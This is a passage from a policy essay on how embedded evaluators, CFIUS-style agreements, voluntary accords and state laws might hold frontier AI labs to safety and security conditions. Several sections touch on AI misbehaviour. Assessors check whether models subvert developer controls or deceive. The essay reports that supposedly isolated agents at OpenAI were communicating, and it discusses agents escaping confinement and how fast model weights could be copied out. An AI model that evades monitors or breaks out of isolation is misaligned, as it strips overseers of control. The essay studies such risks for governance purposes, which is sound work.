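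Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected this comparison when Amodei first made it. Bank examiners work for the government, and banks cannot opt out of them, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also pointed out that METR has only about 35 employees, that some of them have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it accepts free use of the labs' models, which is worth money.

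Gyges is right about who has the power, but his claim that Anthropic made the comparison in bad faith goes well beyond his evidence. The point about tokens seems weaker than the one about friendships. METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive without any one lab's tokens. The influence of friendships is harder to rule out. The best test is whether METR publishes conclusions that Anthropic would dislike, which it did in November.

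### METR disputes Anthropic's August risk report

METR had been working at Anthropic since August 12. Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the research that produces the next generation of models. If that speed-up is large enough, a lab's models could improve faster than its safety work.

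The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. One benchmark index gave 1.9 times, but only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less confident. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. From the figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR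 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only someone with inside access can find this kind of problem, because the public statement was arguably true and an outside reader could not tell how close it was to being false.

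METR published its review on November 5. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence, but Anthropic may have been about to reach the same conclusion anyway.

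### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a fair reason for the redactions, since details of how one lab sped up its research would be useful to every other lab. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore cannot check the most important judgments, and have to trust METR's reading of evidence that another careful evaluator might have interpreted differently.

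Redaction on this scale was new. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond the redactions it noted. The difference may simply reflect the subject, because evidence about how fast a lab is improving is more valuable to competitors than evidence about how its agents behave.

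METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are, even if they cannot see the missing information.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of what each will do:

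- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another test of the company's monitors.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
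- Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo Research has the largest team whose size is known. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with roughly 27 for METR's assessment at Anthropic and three for the March test. Mowshowitz points out that Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to oversight because its main audience is the company it is examining.

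The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for further access. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

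Critics raised similar concerns about the whole program. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the program's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's assessors, they must tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

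Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The restriction matters because an employee worried about a safety problem would have to trust that OpenAI would confirm an embarrassing story or that Apollo could find proof elsewhere.

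Assessors may also have to wait before publishing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI issued in September included time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but there is much less reason for it when assessors find that a company's public statement was misleading.

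### How assessors compare with CFIUS monitors

The third-party monitor under a CFIUS mitigation agreement is the closest equivalent to an embedded assessor. Both depend on an arrangement with the company, but their positions differ in almost every other respect.

| | CFIUS third-party monitor | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The company, if the monitoring agencies approve | Anthropic, by invitation | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff at Transluce |
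| Who pays them? | The company | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free tokens | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Who can dismiss them? | Presumably the company, unless the agreement forbids it | Anthropic can withdraw access | OpenAI can presumably withdraw access |
| What may they see? | What they need to check the agreement's terms | Internal tools, data and staff | Selected models and records; some may talk to approved staff |
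| Who may redact or delay? | They report privately, and the law keeps company information confidential | Anthropic can redact any non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions and time before publication |
| To whom do they report? | The monitoring agencies | Anthropic and the public | OpenAI and the public; Transluce also reports to a board committee |
| Must anyone act on a finding? | No, but agencies can demand a fix and CFIUS can impose a fine | No known duty | No known duty, but the board committee can stop a release |

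CFIUS monitors report to officials who can fine the company, whereas no one who reads an embedded assessor's report can fine the lab. But the assessors tell the public far more than CFIUS monitors, who disclose almost nothing publicly. METR and Transluce also refuse fees from the labs they assess, which removes one incentive to be lenient that a paid monitor might have.

The most promising entry in the table is the board committee. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, and can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. Under the terms of the 2025 restructuring, the committee can halt the release of a new product. An assessor's findings could therefore lead to a binding decision, although the committee belongs to OpenAI and doesn't have to act on them.

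### The Centre for the Governance of AI's proposals

In September 2026, before most of these arrangements existed, Charnock and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutions published a design for embedded assessments. They want assessors to cover at least three areas: how the lab monitors its internal agents, what restrictions and permissions those agents have, and whether the models behave as intended throughout training and use.

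Their assessors would have the same access as employees who do similar work, or as senior alignment researchers. The lab could refuse their other requests only for a specific reason, which it would have to tell them. At OpenAI, by contrast, Transluce has to ask for each extension, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Under the proposal, assessments would be continuous because labs change their models and systems so often. Periodic reviews would be acceptable only as a temporary substitute, and a serious incident would trigger a separate investigation. METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to continuous assessment. The first engagements at OpenAI run for a fixed period, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

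Assessors would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including any recommendations the lab had not yet addressed. The lab could redact sensitive information, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavorable. If a problem appears at a random moment and the next report catches it, the average wait is half the interval between reports, or about six weeks. At the 2025 rate, CFIUS site visits are almost six years apart, so the average wait would be nearly three years.

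The proposals for what happens next are weaker. A named senior employee would be accountable for the lab's response, and the lab would publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. A government agency would become involved only later, as the practice matures, and only in particularly serious cases where everything else had failed.

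That order is realistic for a voluntary scheme, since few labs would invite an assessor who reported straight to a regulator. But it leaves the decision inside the company when an outside authority would be most useful. At TuSimple, the majority shareholders removed the directors who were meant to restrain them, and a new owner of an AI lab might do the same to a board that sided with an assessor.

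### Objections from the labs' side

Labs worry most about protecting their secrets. An assessor working in the building may overhear conversations or see systems outside the scope of the review, and can remember a method without copying a file. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised access, company-owned devices, separate workspaces and a waiting period before an assessor may join a competitor. Certain senior US bank examiners face a similar restriction and must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strict enough rules, assessors could pose less of a risk than employees, who may be able to move directly to a rival.

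This is a good answer for people who are physically at the lab, but it doesn't cover what they take back to their own organization. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on site should reduce this kind of risk, because the material can stay on the lab's own machines.

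The second objection is that vetting, supervised workspaces and interviews take up engineers' and lawyers' time. The paper responds that labs already do much of this whenever they hire someone, and that the results can help with reports that California law requires. It also suggests standard contracts and a single contact person at the lab. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident temporarily slowed its model development and caused "great cost", so an assessment that prevented one such incident could easily save a lab more time and money than it used.

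The main constraint may be evaluators' capacity. Few organizations are qualified to do this work, and METR and Apollo are now each committed to long engagements while still being expected to test models before release. CFIUS agencies had the same problem when the number of agreements grew faster than their staff.

Assessments also expose labs to legal risk, because a court may later demand an assessor's report as evidence. Capital One, for example, had to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A lab that stays out of a voluntary system creates no such record, so the system can penalize the more conscientious companies. Charnock and colleagues propose agreed procedures for court demands and publication, and a right for the lab to correct factual errors. But they mostly accept the risk, because they think an assessment that could never embarrass the company would not be worth much.

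One of their suggestions, exit clauses that let a lab withdraw before the assessors publish, would undermine that principle. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but a company with something to hide would use it when the public most needed the report.

### An owner who doesn't want assessors

Every engagement so far took place at a lab whose leaders agreed to it and its scope, chose when it began, and had some reason to want it to go well. Most of the work was done in a few months when the Hugging Face incident had made the whole industry look careless. The vulnerabilities that METR found were mistakes by companies that wanted their monitoring to work, and finding those is very different from finding something that managers have deliberately concealed.

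An unwilling owner could obstruct OpenAI's assessors without breaking the terms those assessors have accepted. It could approve few employees for interviews, refuse to confirm what those employees said, turn down requests for further access and ask for extensive redactions. Apollo and Transluce could tell the public about these obstacles but could not remove them.

No lab has changed owners during any of these engagements either. CFIUS agreements bind whoever buys the company, while a six-week pilot would probably end before a sale closed. Anthropic's commitment is meant to last, but Amodei made it, and it isn't clear that it would bind a buyer who disagreed with him.

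The assessors have also done little work on control over who can copy the model weights, the security condition that would matter most in a foreign purchase. Charnock and colleagues list protecting weights as an area for later, and they knew of no trial of even the simpler task of assessing the restrictions on a lab's internal agents. A government that wanted embedded assessors to enforce a mitigation agreement would be asking for work they haven't yet tried.

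Even under a hostile owner, assessors with a right to publish could tell the public within days if the owner expelled them or cut their access. A company under a confidential CFIUS agreement, by contrast, could dismiss its monitor without anyone outside government knowing. The hostile owner could still give an innocent explanation, such as cost or a preference for another evaluator, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it was true.

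## Whether these structures could hold an AI lab to its conditions

Bad publicity may not stop an owner who has already decided that breaking a promise is worth it. To hold a lab to a condition after a sale, a government would need an arrangement that passes six tests:

- A law or contract binds the new owner to the condition.
- Somebody can observe whether the lab is meeting it.
- An inspector has enough access to check, and doesn't depend on the lab for the job.
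- A breach costs the people responsible more than they gain, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices.
- The government can respond before most of the harm happens.
- The parties can reverse whatever harm happens anyway.

A slow response and a modest fine may be enough when harm is easy to reverse, but when harm is permanent, the arrangement has to prevent the breach. A penalty then helps only if fear of it changes what people do beforehand.

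### What each instrument can do

The table applies the tests to the main instruments, using one security condition and one safety condition as examples.

| Instrument | Keeping the owner away from model weights | Testing models before release |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy board | Can block visits and other contact, but relies on staff to report breaches | Can choose a chief executive who takes testing seriously, but has no stated duty to do so |
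| Security officer | Can refuse access before a breach happens | Usually has no power over releases |
| Third-party monitor | Can compare access logs and network controls with the rules | Needs skilled evaluators, whose results apply to one version of a model |
| Fine | Arrives after the copying | Can make early release unprofitable, if the condition is clear enough to prove a breach |
| Forced sale | Removes the owner, but not any copy it has made | Removes an owner who pushed for early releases, but the next owner may do the same |

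The instruments suit security conditions better than other kinds, because contact between a lab and its owner leaves records such as visitor logs and network traffic. Security officers and proxy holders are the most useful, since they decide on access or visits in advance. But the lab employs the officer and pays both the proxy holders and the monitor, so none of them is fully independent.

Overseeing a safety condition takes different skills from overseeing a security one. A proxy holder with a career in defense can judge whether to approve a visit, but probably not whether a model's test results are reassuring. The proxy holders' duty to national security would arguably cover a model that helps users build weapons. It is harder to apply that duty to a model that deceives its users in ordinary office work. An agreement would have to name testing as a separate duty and give someone the power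 to stop a release, as the conditions on OpenAI do.

Fines are more promising for safety conditions than for conditions that protect a model's weights from theft. A lab that skips a month of testing gains roughly a month of extra sales, so an agency can estimate the gain and set a fine above it, but nobody can estimate what a hostile government would gain from a copy of the weights.

### A lab sold to a British investor

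Suppose a private British investment company agrees to pay $30 billion for 60 percent of an American lab. Investors from Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand can be exempt from the duty to file with CFIUS, but this buyer might well not qualify. *CFIUS and the “America First” Investment Policy* explains that at least 75 percent of the investor's directors and board observers must come from these countries, as must every owner with 10 percent or more. A Gulf fund with a 12 percent stake in the buyer would end the exemption. The buyer would probably file even if it were exempt, since it is gaining control of the lab and wants protection from a later order to sell.

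Assume that CFIUS clears the deal under a national security agreement with three conditions:

- Only people on an approved list may access the model weights, and nobody who works for the investor may be on the list.
- The government must approve two of the lab's seven directors, and shareholders cannot remove those two without its consent.
- An outside evaluator must test every model before release, and the lab must send the results to the monitoring agency.

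CFIUS might never get the third condition, because it would have to connect the danger to the foreign owner. *CFIUS and the "America First" Investment Policy* also recommends a rule that would make this harder. Before CFIUS could propose any condition, deputy secretaries from the lead agencies would have to agree that it was necessary and narrowly tailored. Stephen Heifetz, who co-wrote the paper, represents companies in CFIUS cases, so his clients would benefit from the rule. Still, the rule is a reasonable protection for an investor from a friendly country.

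Suppose a binding agreement bars an investor from obtaining an AI lab's model weights. An engineer on loan from the investor is helping the lab speed up its servers, and a colleague, to save time, lends him an account that can also read the weights. He copies them one night. The security officer finds the entry in the access log the next morning and reports it the same day. CFIUS could fine the investor up to the value of its stake, or possibly reopen the case and seek a forced sale of its shares. But the investor would still have the weights after either penalty, even though the lab detected and reported the breach promptly.

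If the two approved directors opposed a planned release, the majority shareholders could remove them by written consent, as TuSimple's did. This would breach the condition on the board, and the directors would probably tell the monitoring agency within hours. Whether they were still in office would depend on where the condition was written. If the lab's certificate of incorporation voids any removal made without government consent, they would still be directors. If the condition appears only in a confidential agreement, the removal may be valid under company law, and the government would have to seek a court order or a fine while the seats were empty.

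The government can reverse most of this harm by getting the two directors reinstated, unless the remaining board members have already approved something the two would have opposed. BETA's quorum rule would prevent that, because the board could not act without an approved director. Existing instruments handle this condition better than the other two.

It can be unclear whether a lab has breached the condition on testing. For example, the evaluator tests a model in March. In April the lab trains it further to follow instructions better, decides the change is minor, and releases it without a new test. The agreement covers "every model" but doesn't define when a changed model becomes a new one. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers already update their models' weights almost every week.

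The evaluator could make such changes visible by recording a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Altering even one weight changes the code. A monitor could compare the hash of the tested model with that of the released one without having to judge how important any change was.

If the agreement required a full test of every update, testing would soon fall behind. If a test takes three weeks and the lab makes one update a week, the evaluator finishes one test for every three updates. The agreement would need a quick automatic test for small updates and a full test for larger ones, with a definition of "small" that the lab cannot write alone.

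If the model runs only on the lab's servers, the lab can withdraw it within minutes. This limits further harm but does not undo a cyberattack a user has already carried out with it. If the lab has published the weights, withdrawing the model achieves very little. The largest fine CFIUS has imposed, $60 million, is 0.2 percent of what this investor paid. A lab could easily earn more than that by releasing a model early.

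### Why controls on the weights have to come first

Suppose that the weights take up 2 terabytes, about the size of a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, copying them takes

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) / (10¹⁰ bits per second) = 1,600 seconds

or about 27 minutes. A thief who would accept a slightly worse model could first compress it to half a byte per parameter, which would cut the transfer to less than seven minutes.

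No sanction in the CFIUS record works nearly this fast. The emergency court order against TuSimple took about three weeks. Even an order issued within an hour would come too late, and no order can restore secrecy once somebody has hidden a copy. Penalties can still persuade managers to pay for good controls, which are the only way to keep the weights secret.

One useful control is a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. If the security team needs 24 hours to notice and stop a transfer, the limit should be no more than about 185 megabits per second, less than 2 percent of the connection's capacity. The lab would also have to track the total over weeks, because a thief could take the weights in small amounts. It would need separate limits for its models' answers to users, and it would have to stop people from plugging in portable drives, since a pocket-sized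 drive can hold 2 terabytes.

These controls should be working before the investor gets any access. In the $18 million CFIUS case, the parties closed the deal before the sensitive assets were in the protected subsidiary. A better agreement would delay closing until an outside auditor had tried and failed to take a dummy file the size of the weights out of the lab. This test would cost little compared with a $30 billion purchase and would produce a clear result.

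### When an AI agent needs access

Mitigation agreements usually control access person by person. The Pentagon's rules, for example, require outside directors to be resident US citizens with security clearances. This approach is hard to apply when AI agents do much of a lab's work, because an agent has no nationality or clearance and cannot go to prison for lying to the government.

If an agreement allows only "authorized persons" to access the weights, a strict reading would prohibit the lab from using AI agents to manage the servers that hold them. A loose reading would treat agents as ordinary software outside the rule, so an unauthorized person could access the weights by asking an agent. A better rule would limit an agent's access to what every person who can give it instructions or read its output is allowed to access.

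For example, the British investor's finance team might ask one of the lab's agents to forecast computing costs, which it does by reading the training logs. By asking the agent the right questions, the team could learn which training methods worked, even though nobody at the investor ever opens a log. Under the stricter rule, either the agent would lose access to the logs or the investor's staff would lose access to the agent. This would be less convenient for the lab, since an agent is most useful when it can draw on many sources at once.

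The security officer could also receive too many requests to review individually. If 500 agents each made 40 requests a day to sensitive systems, the total would be 20,000. An officer who spent one minute on each could review 480 in an eight-hour day, or about 2 percent. The officer would instead have to approve general rules for software to apply. A monitor would need to test that software, which would raise some of the same difficulties as inspecting TikTok's code.

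The lab could use other agents to review the requests, but they may share the same weaknesses, particularly if they run on the same model. It also can't assume that agents will stay confined. Before the Hugging Face break-in, agents at OpenAI that were supposed to be isolated were communicating with one another. An agreement could make a named employee answerable for each agent, but this works only if the logs are complete enough for that employee to know what the agent did.

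The agents may also run on the model that the agreement protects, in which case the lab has to keep a model away from the file containing its own weights. Agreements written for foreign engineers did not have to address a similar problem.

### The September 2026 accord

If an American company bought the same lab, CFIUS would have no role, and the authority for all three conditions would have to come from elsewhere. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), its main steps are for each company to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess them, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

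The document is less than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Under its terms, the internal controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the companies should stop their models from hacking other systems "in unintended ways". The companies also agreed to meet regularly.

Mitigation agreements commonly include an auditor and a board committee, but nothing makes the ones in the accord between Trump and the AI CEOs compulsory. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that Trump also said he was considering a board of about ten people to police AI safety.

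Trump argued for self-policing on the grounds that "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A lab has some reason to prevent a disaster, because it could lose its customers, but it has less reason to prevent harm that nobody can trace back to it. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

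In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered. The accord got six large companies to accept outside audits in principle, while Congress could not agree on a law. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that broke the principles, but he told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by New Vision, that companies cannot simply ignore such codes. For instance, a person suing a lab might cite the accord as evidence of what a careful developer does.

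If a lab were sold, the buyer would inherit no legal duty from the accord, because it is voluntary. Microsoft, which develops its own models and holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign it. The auditors are also supposed to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That is a poor standard after a takeover, because a new owner can change what the designers intend.

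### Export controls and the unpublished framework

The federal government had already intervened at a lab more forcefully in June. Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they planned to release it to other trusted partners. The order said that nothing in this part authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

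The order covers less than the safety condition in the example would. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities. A model unusually good at helping someone make a pathogen, but not at hacking, would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety toward protection against external threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

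On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then received approval for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that Congress never explicitly authorized.

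The center is a think tank that often opposes Trump, but the main facts it reports don't depend on its politics. The Anthropic case shows that the government can get a model withdrawn quickly without a foreign buyer, a mitigation agreement or a court hearing. OpenAI's behavior suggests that other labs noticed. Under the six tests, the withdrawal counts as a fast response and a very large sanction.

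The legal basis is much less secure. Export controls are designed to keep technology from going abroad, and a court might not accept that they give the government a general power over releases at home. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not published it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented labs from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British investor's government might be unable to test the lab's models.

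### State laws and government contracts

State laws have a clearer basis than either federal approach, and they don't depend on who owns the lab. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

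Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits. It is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. A lab that changed owners at the end of 2026 would therefore have at least a year under its new management before its first required audit.

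These laws would help somewhat to enforce the testing condition. An outside auditor could find that a lab had skipped tests it promised to run, and a whistleblower could reveal it sooner. But a new owner could presumably publish a weaker framework and then comply with it. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is about 18 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and far less for the largest labs. Reporting a theft of the weights within 72 hours may help officials trace it but cannot prevent it.

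Federal law might also override some state rules. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill that would create a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws. The Justice Department has already joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. An agreement that relied on an Illinois audit would need a substitute in case the audit requirement was overridden.

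The government could impose conditions through its contracts without a new law. If the lab does classified work, the Pentagon can demand the protections it required from BETA and Leonardo DRS, although these are designed to deal with foreign owners. An agency can also write security or testing requirements into an ordinary purchase contract. But a lab with enough commercial customers can turn down the contract. The terms also usually concern the service the agency is buying, so they may not cover the lab's other models.

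The government can use its buying power for other purposes too. During a dispute over military use of AI, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, while OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon and changed some terms after public criticism. Lawfare, a legal publication, calls this "a procurement framework carrying questions it was never designed to answer". A lab could reasonably conclude from the dispute that a condition in its contract might depend on its relations with the White House.

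A new federal law could avoid most of these gaps by applying to any buyer, naming an agency to enforce it, and binding later owners as CFIUS agreements do. The Congressional Research Service lists a House bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and the Center for American Progress mentions two more recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. But Trump opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has called consensus in Congress "elusive", according to Duball.

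### The case for federal security duties

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of leading labs as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The best argument for this is that most of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the lab.

Suppose the theft of its model weights would cost a lab $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. A new security control costs $200 million and lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point. It saves the lab an expected $100 million, so the lab has no financial reason to buy it, but it saves society as a whole an expected $1 billion. These figures are invented, but the gap between the private and the public loss is probably real whether the lab's owner is British or American.

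A modest federal law could impose three requirements on the largest labs without officials having to decide whether a model was safe. The labs would have to pass an outside test of the security controls on their model weights. They would have to notify the government before moving weights abroad or before a change of control, as cleared defense contractors already do when they negotiate with a foreign buyer. They would also have to report a suspected theft within hours.

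Safety duties are harder to justify in the same detail because people disagree more about what to require. There is public support for doing something. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported by The Straits Times, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But legislators can't use a poll like this to decide which tests a lab should run.

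### Objections and replies

Safety terms are often too vague to enforce. Some critics made this complaint about the September accord, and a law that required models to be "safe" would have the same problem, because officials would decide what the word meant after something had gone wrong. Legislators can reduce the problem by requiring specific actions that an inspector can check, such as running a named test, sending in the results and waiting a fixed number of days before release. But a model could pass every named test and still be dangerous in a way nobody had thought to test, so somebody would have to keep revising the list of tests.

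The government may not have enough experts to do that. The June executive order relied on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources agencies would have for some of the technical work or which organizations should do it. Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough in any case. He proposes that the government authorize and oversee several private bodies, which would certify labs that chose to join. Certified labs would be protected from certain lawsuits when customers misused their models. He also wants the certifiers to examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, because individual models change often.

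This would give a domestic lab a reason to accept oversight, much as the safe harbor does for a company that files with CFIUS. But the private bodies would compete for the same few evaluators, and a lab might choose the most lenient body. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against bodies lowering their standards to attract labs. A harder problem is that a new owner could leave the system and give up the legal protection. That protection also concerns lawsuits over misuse by customers, so it gives a lab little reason to guard its weights.

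Oversight is expensive, even for companies that pose no risk. *CFIUS and the “America First” Investment Policy* estimates that CFIUS could review more than 10,000 deals a year, although it reviews only 300 to 500. The paper argues that the largest cost probably comes from thousands of companies paying lawyers to work out whether the rules apply to them. Many investors also keep their stakes below 10 percent to avoid CFIUS review, which can leave start-ups short of money.

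A law for leading labs could avoid most of this because only a few companies develop leading models, and those companies know that they do. A revenue threshold like New York's would spare nearly all start-ups and leave the remaining cost to companies that can afford it, but it would miss a small lab with an unusually capable model.

Political misuse is a more serious objection, and the events of 2026 make it hard to dismiss. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who secretly gives one party early access to a new model before an election, or who delays a company's release to help a competitor in which his family has invested. It has no evidence that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models. Political donations could also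 lead to favoritism. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025, according to The Straits Times. The donation does not show that OpenAI received favorable treatment, but outsiders cannot rule that out when the approval process is secret.

The center proposes giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overturn the decision. This would differ greatly from CFIUS, where the law keeps most information confidential and courts cannot review the president's findings. It would also help to leave officials less to decide, for example by having them check whether two hashes match, since the result doesn't depend on the company's relations with the White House. Some details would still have to stay secret, because publishing ways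 to steal a lab's weights would help thieves.

Finally, labs might leave the country. Trump has already suggested that data centers could be "forced to go overseas" if local opposition to them continues, and a lab could make the same threat about safety rules. The threat is only partly credible. A lab can send its weights abroad in half an hour, but it also needs data centers, which take years to build, and advanced American chips, which often require an export license. It might not escape regulation either. New Vision reports that more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, signed a declaration in September 2026 that labs should have to test their most capable models and let outsiders review them. Britain did not sign, so the British investor might still see some advantage in moving the lab to London. If labs had to give notice before moving weights abroad, officials could at least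 respond before the transfer began.
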